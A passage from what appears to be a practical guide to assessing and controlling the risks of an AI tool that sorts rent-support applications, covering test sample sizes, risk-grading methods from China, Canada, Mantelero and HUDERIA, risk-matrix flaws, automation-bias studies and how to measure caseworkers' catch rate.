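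The first 100 files were enough to reveal the problem, but the larger test becomes necessary when the firm says the problem is fixed. Suppose the new version gets 4 of 100 files wrong. The interval runs from about 2% to 10%, so the true rate could still be 8%. If it gets 28 of 700 wrong, the interval is about 3% to 6%, and the office can be fairly confident that the tool has improved. The second test must use new files, since the firm may have adjusted the tool to the old ones.

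A random sample of 1,000 files is enough for a first look at the rent tool, but the office should have about 700 in other languages and 750 in the official one before it relies on the error rates. Even 700 files will not give a reliable rate for each language. If only 40 are in Tigrinya and the tool handles them all correctly, its true error rate in that language could still be about 7%. For small groups, the office will learn more from reading every file with an interpreter than from calculating a percentage. The risk grade covers how serious the remaining errors are.

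### From a silent trial to real use

Old files can't show how well the tool handles this year's form or a new scanner. The office can test this with a silent trial, in which the tool processes each new application but caseworkers don't see its recommendations. They sort the applications as before, and testers later compare the caseworkers' decisions with the tool's. No applicant waits longer because of the trial. About ten applications a day arrive in other languages, so collecting 700 of them takes about 70 working days.

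A silent trial can't test for over-reliance, because caseworkers can't rely on recommendations they don't see. To test for it, the office needs a limited, observed pilot in real use. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes one such pilot, which a hospital organisation in the English NHS ran in 2024 with a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The pilot ran in nine outpatient services from 25 March to 17 June, and in four from 12 August to 1 November. Data analysts supplied figures from the live health records, while researchers studied how staff used the model. The two groups presented early findings at weekly meetings so that the services could get help while the pilot was still running.

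The rent office would need both kinds of evidence. Its records can show that a caseworker accepted 97 of 100 recommendations, but not whether the caseworker read the files first. Somebody has to watch the caseworker work to find that out.

Such studies take longer than most project plans allow. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* reviewed 13 evaluations of AI in use, and only four had interim results. Managers in a hurry may prefer an estimate of the savings. National Health Executive reports estimated savings of more than £44 million across 150,000 patients from an NHS tool that helps clinicians make urgent treatment decisions. That average of nearly £300 a patient doesn't show whether patients who speak little English did as well as the rest.

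## Grading the risk

The tests of the rent-support tool produced an error rate for each group of applicants. The office then gives the tool a risk grade to decide how much more checking it needs, given these errors, and who may approve it.

### What the grade decides

A grade reduces many findings to one of a few levels, and the organisation attaches duties to each level in advance. The rent office might use four:

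| Grade | Who approves the tool | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The project manager | A short test on old files |
| Medium | The caseworkers' manager | A full test on old files |
| High | The head of housing | An outside review and a limited pilot |
| Very high | Nobody | The office changes the design or drops the tool |

The office should agree on this table before it grades any risks. An outside review takes months, so a manager who wants the tool running by spring has a reason to avoid one by grading the risk "medium".

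The first grade describes the risk before any control measures. For the rent tool, this means assuming that caseworkers accept every recommendation. If the office assumed that caseworkers catch most errors, it would be relying on a safeguard it has not yet tested.

Methods for assigning the grade differ mainly in how they combine several kinds of harm.

### China's draft standard: the strictest level prevails

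The Chinese committee TC260 recommended five grades for AI applications in its January guide. A draft national standard followed on 15 July 2026 with a method for assigning them. Mok (2026) translates its title as *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, and China Briefing (2026) describes how the method works.

Assessors first classify the application by its scenario, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services; by its task, which may be generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously; and by how capable and autonomous the system is. The rent tool would count as decision support in a public service. If the office later let it send query letters itself, its task would move towards autonomous control, and the office would have to classify the tool again.

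The assessors then consider how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The five risk levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The whole application receives the highest level that applies.

For the rent tool, an assessor might grade a leak of bank statements "general", slower payment for people who write in another language "relatively serious", and the loss of a home "major". The tool as a whole would then be graded "major". Excellent data security would not lower that grade, because the method does not let a low risk in one area offset a high risk in another.

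The rule has two drawbacks. A tool with one major risk gets the same grade as a tool with ten. And if assessors include every disaster they can imagine, almost any application ends up near the top of the risk scale, so they have to consider carefully how likely each disaster is.

The draft may still be open to comment. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on National Standard* both give the closing date as 13 September 2027, 14 months after the draft's release. The year may be an error, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release. Anyone who wants to comment should check the committee's own notice.

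Other Chinese texts grade risk differently. TC260's framework of September 2026 grades it by scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, so a rent tool used in ten cities could rank above the same tool used in one. An industry standard in force since 1 November has four levels. Song (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力*, gives a small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation as examples of the lowest level, low risk, and a halt to its key business or a leak of its key data as examples of the highest, severe risk. These examples all concern harm to organisations, so they give an assessor no guidance on grading an eviction.

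### Canada's questionnaire: points and thresholds

Canadian federal departments calculate their grade. The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures that reduce risk. Each answer is worth a fixed number of points. The risk questions add up to the raw impact score:

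| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a department scores less than 80% of these, its current score equals its raw score. If it scores 80% or more, it deducts 15% from the raw score:

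current score = raw score × 0.85

The department then divides the current score by 169 and reads off the impact level:

| Share of the maximum | Level | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | I | Little to none |
| 26% to 50% | II | Moderate |
| 51% to 75% | III | High |
| 76% to 100% | IV | Very high |

Suppose the rent tool had a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and therefore Level III. With 61 mitigation points, or 79%, the office gets no deduction. With 62 points, it passes the 80% mark and gets a 15% deduction, which lowers the score to 76.5 and the tool to Level II. So one point on a question about consultation could determine whether the tool counts as high-impact, though the deduction can never lower a tool by more than one level.

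Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. Only a new assessment with updated information can lower the risk level, even after the department has carried out the measures that the level requires.

Under the questionnaire's instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it is hard to defend for risk questions, where not knowing can lower the recorded risk. If the software firm will not explain how its model works, the rent office records less risk than if the firm had explained it and the answer was bad. An office that borrows the questionnaire should reverse this rule for the risk questions.

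Tools that sort cases can score low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps staff manage their work on benefit claims reports a raw score of 30 on an earlier version of the questionnaire. That put the tool at Level I, so the department did not need peer review or have to notify claimants. The grade may be right for that tool, but a rent office should not assume that its own tool would get the same grade just because it also sorts cases.

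Mantelero objects that, in the version he examined, effects on fundamental rights accounted for at most 20 of 126 points, compared with 44 for data. He also found no evidence for the 80% threshold or the 15% deduction. The questionnaire has grown since then, but the data section is still worth slightly more than the impact section. A department could therefore receive more points for poorly documented data than for harm to the people it serves.

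### Mantelero's method: a separate grade for each right

Mantelero's May 2026 advice for EU-funded researchers is to rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. His method allows no numeric scores or averaging across rights, and it produces no total.

The assessors make four judgments about each right and combine them in pairs:

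1. They rate the probability of harm, and the exposure, which is how much of the group at risk the harm could reach. Together these give the likelihood.
2. They rate the gravity of the harm, and the effort needed to overcome and reverse it. Together these give the severity.
3. They combine likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right.

Each combination uses a small table, usually with four levels on each side. Mantelero prefers four because an even number has no middle level for an undecided assessor to choose. He wants experts to design the tables for each case and record every design choice.

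A bank that screens loan requests might fill in the ratings like this:

| Judgment | Equal treatment | Protection of personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High: in tests, the software often refused good applicants from one district | Low: the bank has used the same secure system for years |
| Exposure | High: it reads every application from that district | Medium: a leak would reach some of the applicants |
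| Likelihood | High | Low |
| Gravity | High: a family cannot buy a home | Medium: strangers could see salaries |
| Effort | Medium: the family can try another bank | Medium: the bank can warn people but not recall the data |
| Severity | High | Medium |
| Overall impact | High | Low |

The bank reports a "high" impact on one right and a "low" impact on another. It may not combine them and call the software "medium", because strong data protection does not help the family that was wrongly refused a loan. A competing interest or legal duty can sometimes justify a high impact, but the assessors consider this only after grading every right.

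Mantelero measures exposure within the group at risk, not the whole population. If a country uses AI to award aid to families with three or more children, the relevant group is those families. The rent office's 8% error rate for people who apply in other languages would fall almost to zero if the office divided the number of errors by the city's whole population.

The method is becoming easier to use. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released free software based on it, which Rijo describes in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026). The user selects the affected rights, gives four ratings for each, adds measures and rates the risk again. The combined form from DPD en xarxa contains the same series of tables. With either one, an office must still judge whether losing three weeks' rent support is "medium" or "high". The Catalan authority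 cautions that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

The separate grades also create a practical problem, because the head of housing has to approve or reject the tool as a whole. The office can solve this by basing the decision on the highest risk grade for any right, much as in the Chinese draft, while keeping the full list of grades in the assessment.

### HUDERIA: four variables and no fixed formula

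The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, takes a looser approach. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider four variables for each possible harm and each affected group. A wrong "query" in the rent office might produce these notes:

- Scale, or how serious the harm is. The household may lose its home.
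- Scope, which covers how many people the harm reaches, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. The tool could delay 200 of the 2,500 applicants in other languages each year.
- Reversibility, or how far the office can restore people to their earlier situation. It can pay the missing money later, but it cannot give back a flat that the landlord has let to someone else.
- Probability, or how likely the harm is. The office has an error rate from its tests, but does not know how many delays end in eviction.

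Harms that look alike in an error count can differ in how reversible they are. Two applicants may each wait three weeks for the same amount of money. One has a patient landlord and has lost nothing once the payment arrives, while the other has had to move in with relatives. The questions on scope also cover effects that build up across systems, such as the city's fraud program treating an old "query" as a warning sign.

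The Council of Europe lets assessors choose how to combine the four variables, whether with a formula, a matrix or a set of rules. It suggests that any method should account for grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many.

An earlier version, which the Alan Turing Institute drafted, did have a formula. Assessors added up points for gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood. The lowest band for the number of people affected was 1 to 10,000. Mantelero pointed out that a health system could discriminate against all 5,000 people with a rare disease in a country and still get the lowest score on that measure. All 2,500 people who applied to the rent office in other languages would also fall into that band.

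Having no formula avoids this mistake, but it means two offices can grade the same facts differently. An office that uses HUDERIA has to write its own rule for combining the variables, and should do so before seeing its test results.

### Should the grade be a number?

Canada's approach has advantages. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, even if one manager is more cautious than the other. A government can compare hundreds of systems and send its few reviewers to the ones with the highest scores. An outsider can also check the arithmetic and ask why a particular answer earned no points.

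The main objection to using a total is that it lets a gain for many people cancel a serious wrong to a few. Suppose the rent tool detects a missing document on the first day for 3,000 applicants a year, and each gets a decision 12 working days sooner. That saves 36,000 days. The 650 people with a wrong "query" lose 15 working days each, or 9,750 in total. The net saving is more than 26,000 days, so the tool looks like a success. But some of those 650 people lose their homes, and faster decisions for other applicants don't help them.

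The office could give an eviction more weight, say 1,000 days. This is better than leaving it out, but the office would then have to defend that number, because the tool might pass with a weight of 500 days and fail with 2,000. Mantelero argues that such values suggest a precision nobody has. No instrument measures how much discrimination a credit score causes, for example.

The blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), from Eight to Late, cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people understand verbal descriptions of risk very differently, even when they have guidance on what the terms mean. One caseworker might rate a risk "high" when another would rate it "medium". Turning the words into numbers afterwards does not help. Scoring "low" as 1 and "high" as 3 does not mean that a high risk is three times as bad as a low one, or that three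 low risks equal a high one.

The objection to numbers is mostly an objection to adding them up. An office can set a limit of 3% on wrong queries in each group, which uses a number without letting one group's good result offset another's bad one. The rent office should use numbers for likelihood, where its tests supply them, and carefully defined words for severity.

### What can go wrong in a risk matrix

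Assessors usually combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a table with one on each axis and a grade in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations use these matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to road building, although little research shows that they improve decisions. He also showed that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

A very small matrix is enough to see how. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the matrix cuts each of them at 0.5:

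| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 0.5 or more | Medium | High |
| Likelihood below 0.5 | Low | Medium |

Suppose a severity of 1 means a loss of €10,000. The first hazard has a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.05, so there is a 51% chance of losing €500. The expected loss (likelihood times loss) is €255. The second hazard has a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49, so there is a 49% chance of losing €4,900, and the expected loss is €2,401.

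The first hazard is just above the likelihood threshold and is graded "medium". The second is just below both thresholds and is graded "low". An office that followed the matrix would deal with the first hazard before the second, even though the first has about a tenth of the expected loss.

Such reversals are most common when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are severe. A matrix can then rank risks worse than chance, as Eight to Late (2009) explains in an account of Cox's argument. The rent office roughly fits this pattern, with many short delays and a few evictions. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks share a cell.

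*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and proposes replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. That is good advice for a factory with thirty years of accident records, but the rent office has less to work with. It knows how often its tool makes a mistake, but has no data on how many of these mistakes lead to an eviction. A full calculation would have to use a guess for that number, and readers could easily overlook the guess in a result with two decimal places.

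Defenders of the matrix also point out that it prompts discussion. A caseworker and a lawyer who disagree about which cell a risk belongs in have to explain what they think will happen to the applicant, and the explanation is often more useful than the grade. The rent office also needs less precision than someone dividing a budget among fifty hazards, because it uses its grade to decide how closely to examine one tool.

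Expected loss is itself open to question as a measure of risk. By that measure, a 1% chance that tenants lose a home they value at €100,000 is no worse than a certain loss of €1,000. Many people would reject this, and a matrix can reflect their view by giving rare but very severe harm a high grade. This departure from expected loss is deliberate, whereas the reversal in the small matrix is an accident of where the lines fall.

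These replies justify using a matrix with care and explaining the judgments built into it, as Cox also recommends. The office can test a few pairs of hazards in its matrix for reversals, write the actual figures beside each grade, and move cases near the boundary between two grades up to the higher one.

### Grading the rent-support tool twice

The rent office defines its levels before it looks at the test results. Likelihood is the share of a group that suffers the harm in a year. It is low below 1%, medium from 1% to 5%, high from 5% to 20% and very high above that. Severity is low for an annoyance, medium for a few weeks without money that the office later pays in full, high for a lasting loss that it can partly repair, and very high for the loss of a home or serious injury. The office then agrees on this matrix:

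| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Very high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| High | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |

The project manager grades the tool first, using the average. A likelihood of 2.6% and a three-week delay are both medium, so the grade is "medium" and the caseworkers' manager could approve the tool without an outside review.

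A caseworker who handles applications in other languages then grades the risk by the worst-affected group and the worst likely result. The likelihood of eviction is lower than the 8% rate of wrong "query" results, because not all of those households lose their homes. If one wrong "query" in twenty ends in eviction, the likelihood is 0.4%, or ten households a year. That is low, but the severity is very high, so the grade is "high". The tool therefore needs an outside review and a limited pilot, and then approval from the head of housing.

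The two graders changed both the group and the harm, so it helps to separate these:

| Group | Three-week delay | Eviction |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2.6%: medium | 0.13%: high |
| Applicants in other languages | 8%: high | 0.4%: high |

Either change is enough to raise the grade. The project manager's "medium" depends on both averaging over all applicants and ending the analysis before anyone is evicted.

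The grade does not depend heavily on the guess about evictions. It would still be "high" if only one wrong "query" in a hundred led to an eviction. If more than one in eight did, the likelihood in the smaller group would pass 1% and the grade would rise to "very high". The office needs a lower limit, or a one-in-a-billion chance of eviction would also count as "high". It could leave out any harm that it expects less than once in ten years.

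If the true error rate in the smaller group were 4%, the lower end of the test's interval, the risk from delay alone would be "medium" for that group too. The grade for eviction would not change, so the office should treat the tool as "high" risk before any measures to reduce it, and use the larger test to find out how many people the tool delays.

The stricter grade needs no special justification. To use the average or leave out eviction, the office must justify the choice in writing, and the person who approves the tool must sign the justification. "Only 2.6% of applicants are affected" is not enough, because that figure is just the average and gives no reason to ignore the 8%. "We pay the landlord directly while a query is open" would be a much better argument, but it describes a control measure, and the office must first show that landlords accept the arrangement.

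## Choosing control measures and checking that they work

The rent office graded its tool "high" risk on the assumption that caseworkers accept every recommendation. It now has to choose measures that reduce the risk, test them, and state how much risk remains. FRA (2025) found that many providers and deployers of high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks systematically.

### Six kinds of measure

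The table lists the measures in order of preference, from those that remove the opportunity for harm to those that depend on somebody noticing a mistake in time.

| Measure | Risk it addresses | How it fails | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop or narrow the use | Every harm from the part the office gives up | Staff keep using the tool for it informally | Usage records show no such use |
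| Limit data, tools and permissions | Leaks, and actions that nobody approved | Someone later restores the access to save time | A tester with the tool's permissions cannot open or send anything else |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Hidden instructions, and output unrelated to the task | New wording gets past the filter, or the filter blocks honest applicants | The filter stops planted attacks and lets ordinary applications through |
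| Have a person review | Errors that someone can see in the file | The reviewer accepts the output without checking | Reviewers catch planted errors |
| Inform people and let them opt out | Harm to people whom the tool serves badly | Nobody understands the notice, or opting out means a longer wait | Applicants can explain the notice, and those who opt out wait no longer |
| Offer appeal and redress | Harm that gets past everything else | People give up, or the money arrives after the eviction | Test appeals lead to a correction within days |

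Narrowing the use is the surest of these measures, but it gives up benefits. If the tool could no longer recommend "query", it would cause none of the 650 wrong delays a year. But if, as assumed earlier, it would have found a missing document on the first day for 3,000 other applicants, they would now wait about 12 working days to hear about it.

Limits on permissions tend to loosen over time. The rent tool cannot send letters today, but in six months a busy manager may ask the software firm to let it send routine ones. For AI that runs in a private cloud, TC260's January draft recommends separate permissions for computing power, storage and applications, which makes it harder for one careless change to give access to all three.

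Filters add to the safeguards that the developer built into the model. They can block prompt injection or send doubtful cases to a person, but how well they pick out doubtful cases depends on technical details that few managers would think to ask about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions. All eight were about equally accurate, at 68% to 70%. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review, this flagged 41.0% of the answers from one version and 0.9% from another. In the rent office, staff would have to review 41 files a day with the first version and about one with the second.

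In the version with 0.9%, where the model wrote out its reasoning first, the answers that the rule let through were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% against 68.5%), so the rule barely helped. One reason may be that Yorke's procedure could pick up the score before the model had reached its final answer. An office that buys a tool with such a rule should ask how many files the rule flags and how many of the tool's errors are among them.

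Telling people about the tool only helps if they can act on the information. In California's food assistance programme, the agency's notice is often the only public explanation of how it applied the rules, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). A rent applicant who is told "We could not find a bank statement for March" can reply that it is on page 12, but "Your application is incomplete" gives them nothing to dispute. Similarly, the applicants whom the tool serves worst cannot use an offer to opt out if it is only in the official language, because they cannot read it.

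Appeals correct harm after it has happened, so they have to be fast. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that welfare applicants must be able to understand the main reasons for an adverse decision and correct errors, without bearing too much of the cost. In the rent office, a caseworker could check a disputed "query" on the same day, and the office could pay for any duplicate documents. A low number of complaints is poor evidence that the appeals process works, so it is better to send a few invented appeals through the system and time them.

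### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Assessments rely on human review more than on any other measure. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is also the safeguard on which every legal regime depends.

The main weakness of human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation, then in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong rating. Newer experiments use language models, and one tested people whose work resembles that of the rent office.

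*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

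Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate answered 76% correctly. The researchers then examined 35 questions for which some participants had received a wrong suggestion. Without any suggestion, caseworkers got 38% of these right. A wrong suggestion reduced that by 18 percentage points, to about a fifth. Accuracy fell most, by about two-thirds, on easy questions that caseworkers could usually answer on their own.

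Participants could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one either. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some participants may not have been trying very hard, since 37% failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared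 with 90.5% in the group with error-free recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without deliberate errors, the physicians given flawed recommendations were right in about 62% of the other three.

That is much better than a fifth, but more than a third of the flawed cases still ended in a wrong diagnosis. The result shows that the training did not fully protect the physicians, but not whether it helped, because every physician in the trial had taken the course.

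Reviewers also pass on discrimination from the AI. In an experiment described by EU Policy Lab (2025), about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, and were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* covers a University of Washington study in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. They selected racial groups at equal rates without AI. According to *BiasLab* (2026), they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when the recommendations were biased. The rent office should therefore not rely on its caseworkers' good intentions to correct the gap between languages.

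### Should human review count as a safeguard?

The best evidence in favour comes from a field trial with 4,681 child-protection cases, reported in *Better Together?* (2025). Workers who had an algorithm did not follow it mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. This result deserves weight because the cases were real, while most research on oversight uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. But the trial is about the benefit of giving workers an algorithm, and it does not show how many of the algorithm's errors they caught.

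A reviewer may also know things that are not in the file. For example, a caseworker who spoke to the applicant yesterday might have learned that the landlord has changed the locks. And applicants can reason with a caseworker, but not with the tool.

But promising human review can make a weak tool look acceptable. The office could buy a tool that makes 650 errors a year, write "a caseworker checks every recommendation", and blame the caseworker when a family loses its home. Reviewers also reject good advice. Even when the chatbot in Los Angeles was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. An outside inspector would have trouble judging whether review works, because there are no easily usable standards and much depends on context, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes.

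Neither side justifies a general answer. The office should measure what share of errors its own caseworkers catch under their normal workload, and count human review as a safeguard only to that extent. Until it has measured this, the assessment should assume that caseworkers catch none.

### Conditions that help reviewers

Time is the most obvious condition. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, while the rent office's caseworkers have three. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A caseworker who has three minutes but needs eight to find a bank statement in a forty-page file will probably trust the tool.

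Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the AI. As Yorke notes, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give reviewers competence, training, authority and support. Participants in the experiments could ignore the AI without explaining themselves to a manager, and many still followed it. Caseworkers who have to write a paragraph for every recommendation they change will presumably change fewer, so the office could require the same short note whether they accept or reject a recommendation.

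Independent information probably helps people more than an explanation from the AI itself. Such explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review court judgments against defendants who never responded. The assistant cites the evidence for its findings, so reviewers can look it up themselves. In 204 paired comparisons, people with the assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it. The rent tool could also help reviewers check its findings by listing the pages where it looked for the bank statement.

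A second model may not be independent of the first. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight versions agreed with one another but disagreed with the human coders. They all used the same model, so they could easily share its mistakes.

Feedback can also help reviewers learn when to distrust a tool. In Los Angeles, caseworkers did not adjust how often they followed the chatbot to match its quality, even over 45 questions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, in which one group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only ChatGPT's recommendations, although the true difference could be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial tested the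 two cues together, so either could be responsible.

The rent office can provide feedback without new software. Once a month, caseworkers could review the previous month's wrong "query" recommendations, including those nobody caught in time.

### Measuring the catch rate

If the caseworkers catch half of the 650 wrong "query" recommendations before a letter goes out, 325 wrong delays a year remain. If they catch only a fifth, 520 remain. Both rates are plausible given the experiments, so the office has to measure how often its own caseworkers catch these errors.

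It can do this by planting errors. Testers take a complete application from last year, change the name and dates, attach a false "query" and put the application among a caseworker's new files. The software holds back any resulting letter. Caseworkers should know that the office does this, but not which files are tests. The results should not count in anyone's performance review.

The planted errors have to be rare. Over 250 working days a year, each of the ten caseworkers gets a real wrong "query" about once every four days. Several planted ones a day would make them more alert than usual and inflate the catch rate. Planting two per caseworker per week gives 100 in five weeks. If they catch 50 of these, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 40% to 60%, so between 260 and 390 wrong delays a year would remain. The testers should also count how often caseworkers reject a correct "query", since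 those applicants lose the benefit of the tool.

### A rule instead of a reviewer

The office could also adopt a rule that no application in another language may be delayed on the tool's recommendation. If the tool recommends "query" for such an application, the application would keep its place in the queue until someone who reads the language confirms that a document is missing.

The table compares the rule with ordinary review. The last column uses the earlier guess that one wrong "query" in twenty ends in eviction.

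| Measure | Other languages | Official language | Wrong delays a year | Evictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 450 | 650 | 33 |
| Review catches a fifth | 160 | 360 | 520 | 26 |
| Review catches half | 100 | 225 | 325 | 16 |
| Rule only | 0 | 450 | 450 | 23 |
| Rule, and review catches a fifth of the rest | 0 | 360 | 360 | 18 |
| Rule, and review catches half of the rest | 0 | 225 | 225 | 11 |

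Review alone has to catch 31% of all errors to match the rule alone. But it is optimistic to assume the same catch rate for both groups, because most caseworkers cannot read the applications in other languages. If they catch half of the errors on applications in the official language and a tenth of those on the others, 405 wrong delays remain, 180 of them affecting people who wrote in another language.

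The rule adds a modest amount of work. If a tenth of the 3,000 correct "query" recommendations are for applications in other languages, the tool will recommend "query" for 500 such applications a year, and 200 of those recommendations will be wrong. Somebody who reads the language will have to check two files a day. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 170 hours a year, or roughly one month's work for one person.

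The rule is also easier to test, because the software can block a letter from printing until a reader has confirmed it. A tester can check in an afternoon whether the block works, whereas a caseworker's attention varies during the week. The rule doesn't help when the tool marks an urgent application "standard", so the office needs a separate measure for that error.

### Writing down each measure

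Each measure needs an entry that links it to a particular risk and a test result. The office's entries for the rule and for ordinary review might look like this, with invented results:

| Field | Rule for other languages | Review in the official language |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A wrong "query" delays payment by three weeks for 200 people a year (range 100 to 375) | The same delay for 450 people a year (range 285 to 705) |
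| Measure | The software blocks the letter until someone who reads the language confirms the gap | The caseworker looks for the document before sending the letter |
| Owner | The head of the interpreting service | The caseworkers' manager |
| Test | Testers try to send 60 unconfirmed letters, by every route | Testers plant 100 wrong recommendations over five weeks |
| Result | Batch printing let 3 letters through. The firm fixed this, and a second test blocked all 60 | Caseworkers caught 50 |
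| Residual risk | No delays from the model alone. The office has not yet counted the readers' own mistakes | About 225 people a year |
| Acceptance | The head of housing, for a three-month pilot, during which the office counts the readers' mistakes | The head of housing, for the same pilot, if caseworkers get six minutes per file |

"Caseworkers receive training" would not be enough in the result row, because it only repeats the measure. The owner should be a named person who can change the measure, and someone else should test it. If the caseworkers' manager both ran the review and tested it, the manager would have a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch.

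The statement of residual risk should give a number and name the group affected. The interval for the catch rate alone gives a range of about 180 to 270 around the estimate of 225, and uncertainty in the error rate widens that range. If the head of housing would accept 225 but not 400, the office needs to run the larger test before it asks for a signature.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

In the rent office, the head of housing approves tools rated "high" risk and therefore accepts the remaining risk. Neither the project manager nor the software firm, which is not accountable for late payments, should do this. According to Yorke, some British guidance also provides for senior staff or an ethics board to approve high-risk AI.

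Whoever decides whether to accept a risk also needs the means to reduce it, because without money for a fix they have little choice but to accept it. The European Commission's report on the EU's code notes that model developers must give the people responsible for risks enough staff, money and information. The rent office is much smaller, but its head of housing also needs a budget for interpreters.

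The head of housing accepts a risk that falls mainly on other people, and should therefore explain in writing why the office cannot reasonably reduce the number further and what it will do for the people it delays. The acceptance should also expire, so that approval for a three-month pilot does not still apply five years later.

### When not to deploy

Setting a limit before the tests makes it easier for the office to decide against using the tool. Suppose the office had adopted the 3% limit on wrong "query" results in each group, to be met after all measures are in place. The rate for applications in the official language is already within the limit. In other languages it is 8%, so review alone would have to catch five of every eight errors, in files that most caseworkers cannot read. If review cannot do that and the office cannot find enough readers for the rule, the tool fails the limit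 and the office should not use it for these applications.

Under TC260's draft, an organisation adjusts the model and tests again if the result narrowly misses the target, and goes back to the design if it misses by a lot. For the rent office, 3.5% in a large test might justify another round of adjustment and testing with the software firm, but 8% means the firm should rethink how the tool reads other languages. The office should also set a date after which it stops waiting for improvements.

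Control measures can also take more work than the tool saves. If caseworkers need ten minutes per file instead of three to catch enough errors, the extra seven minutes on 100 files a day come to nearly 12 hours, the work of about one and a half full-time caseworkers. The tool would have to be very good at finding urgent cases to justify that. If it isn't, the office should reject the tool, hire the two temporary caseworkers it considered at the start, and add the question about eviction dates to the form.

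## Preparing the emergency response

Even with the rule for other languages and caseworkers catching half of the remaining errors, the rent-support tool wrongly delays about 225 households a year. The head of housing has accepted that number for the pilot. The emergency plan covers failures that nobody has accepted, such as a new model version that starts overlooking bank statements, or a morning when the tool does not start. The office should settle the plan before launch, because otherwise wrong letters will keep going out while staff argue about who is in charge.

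### What counts as an incident

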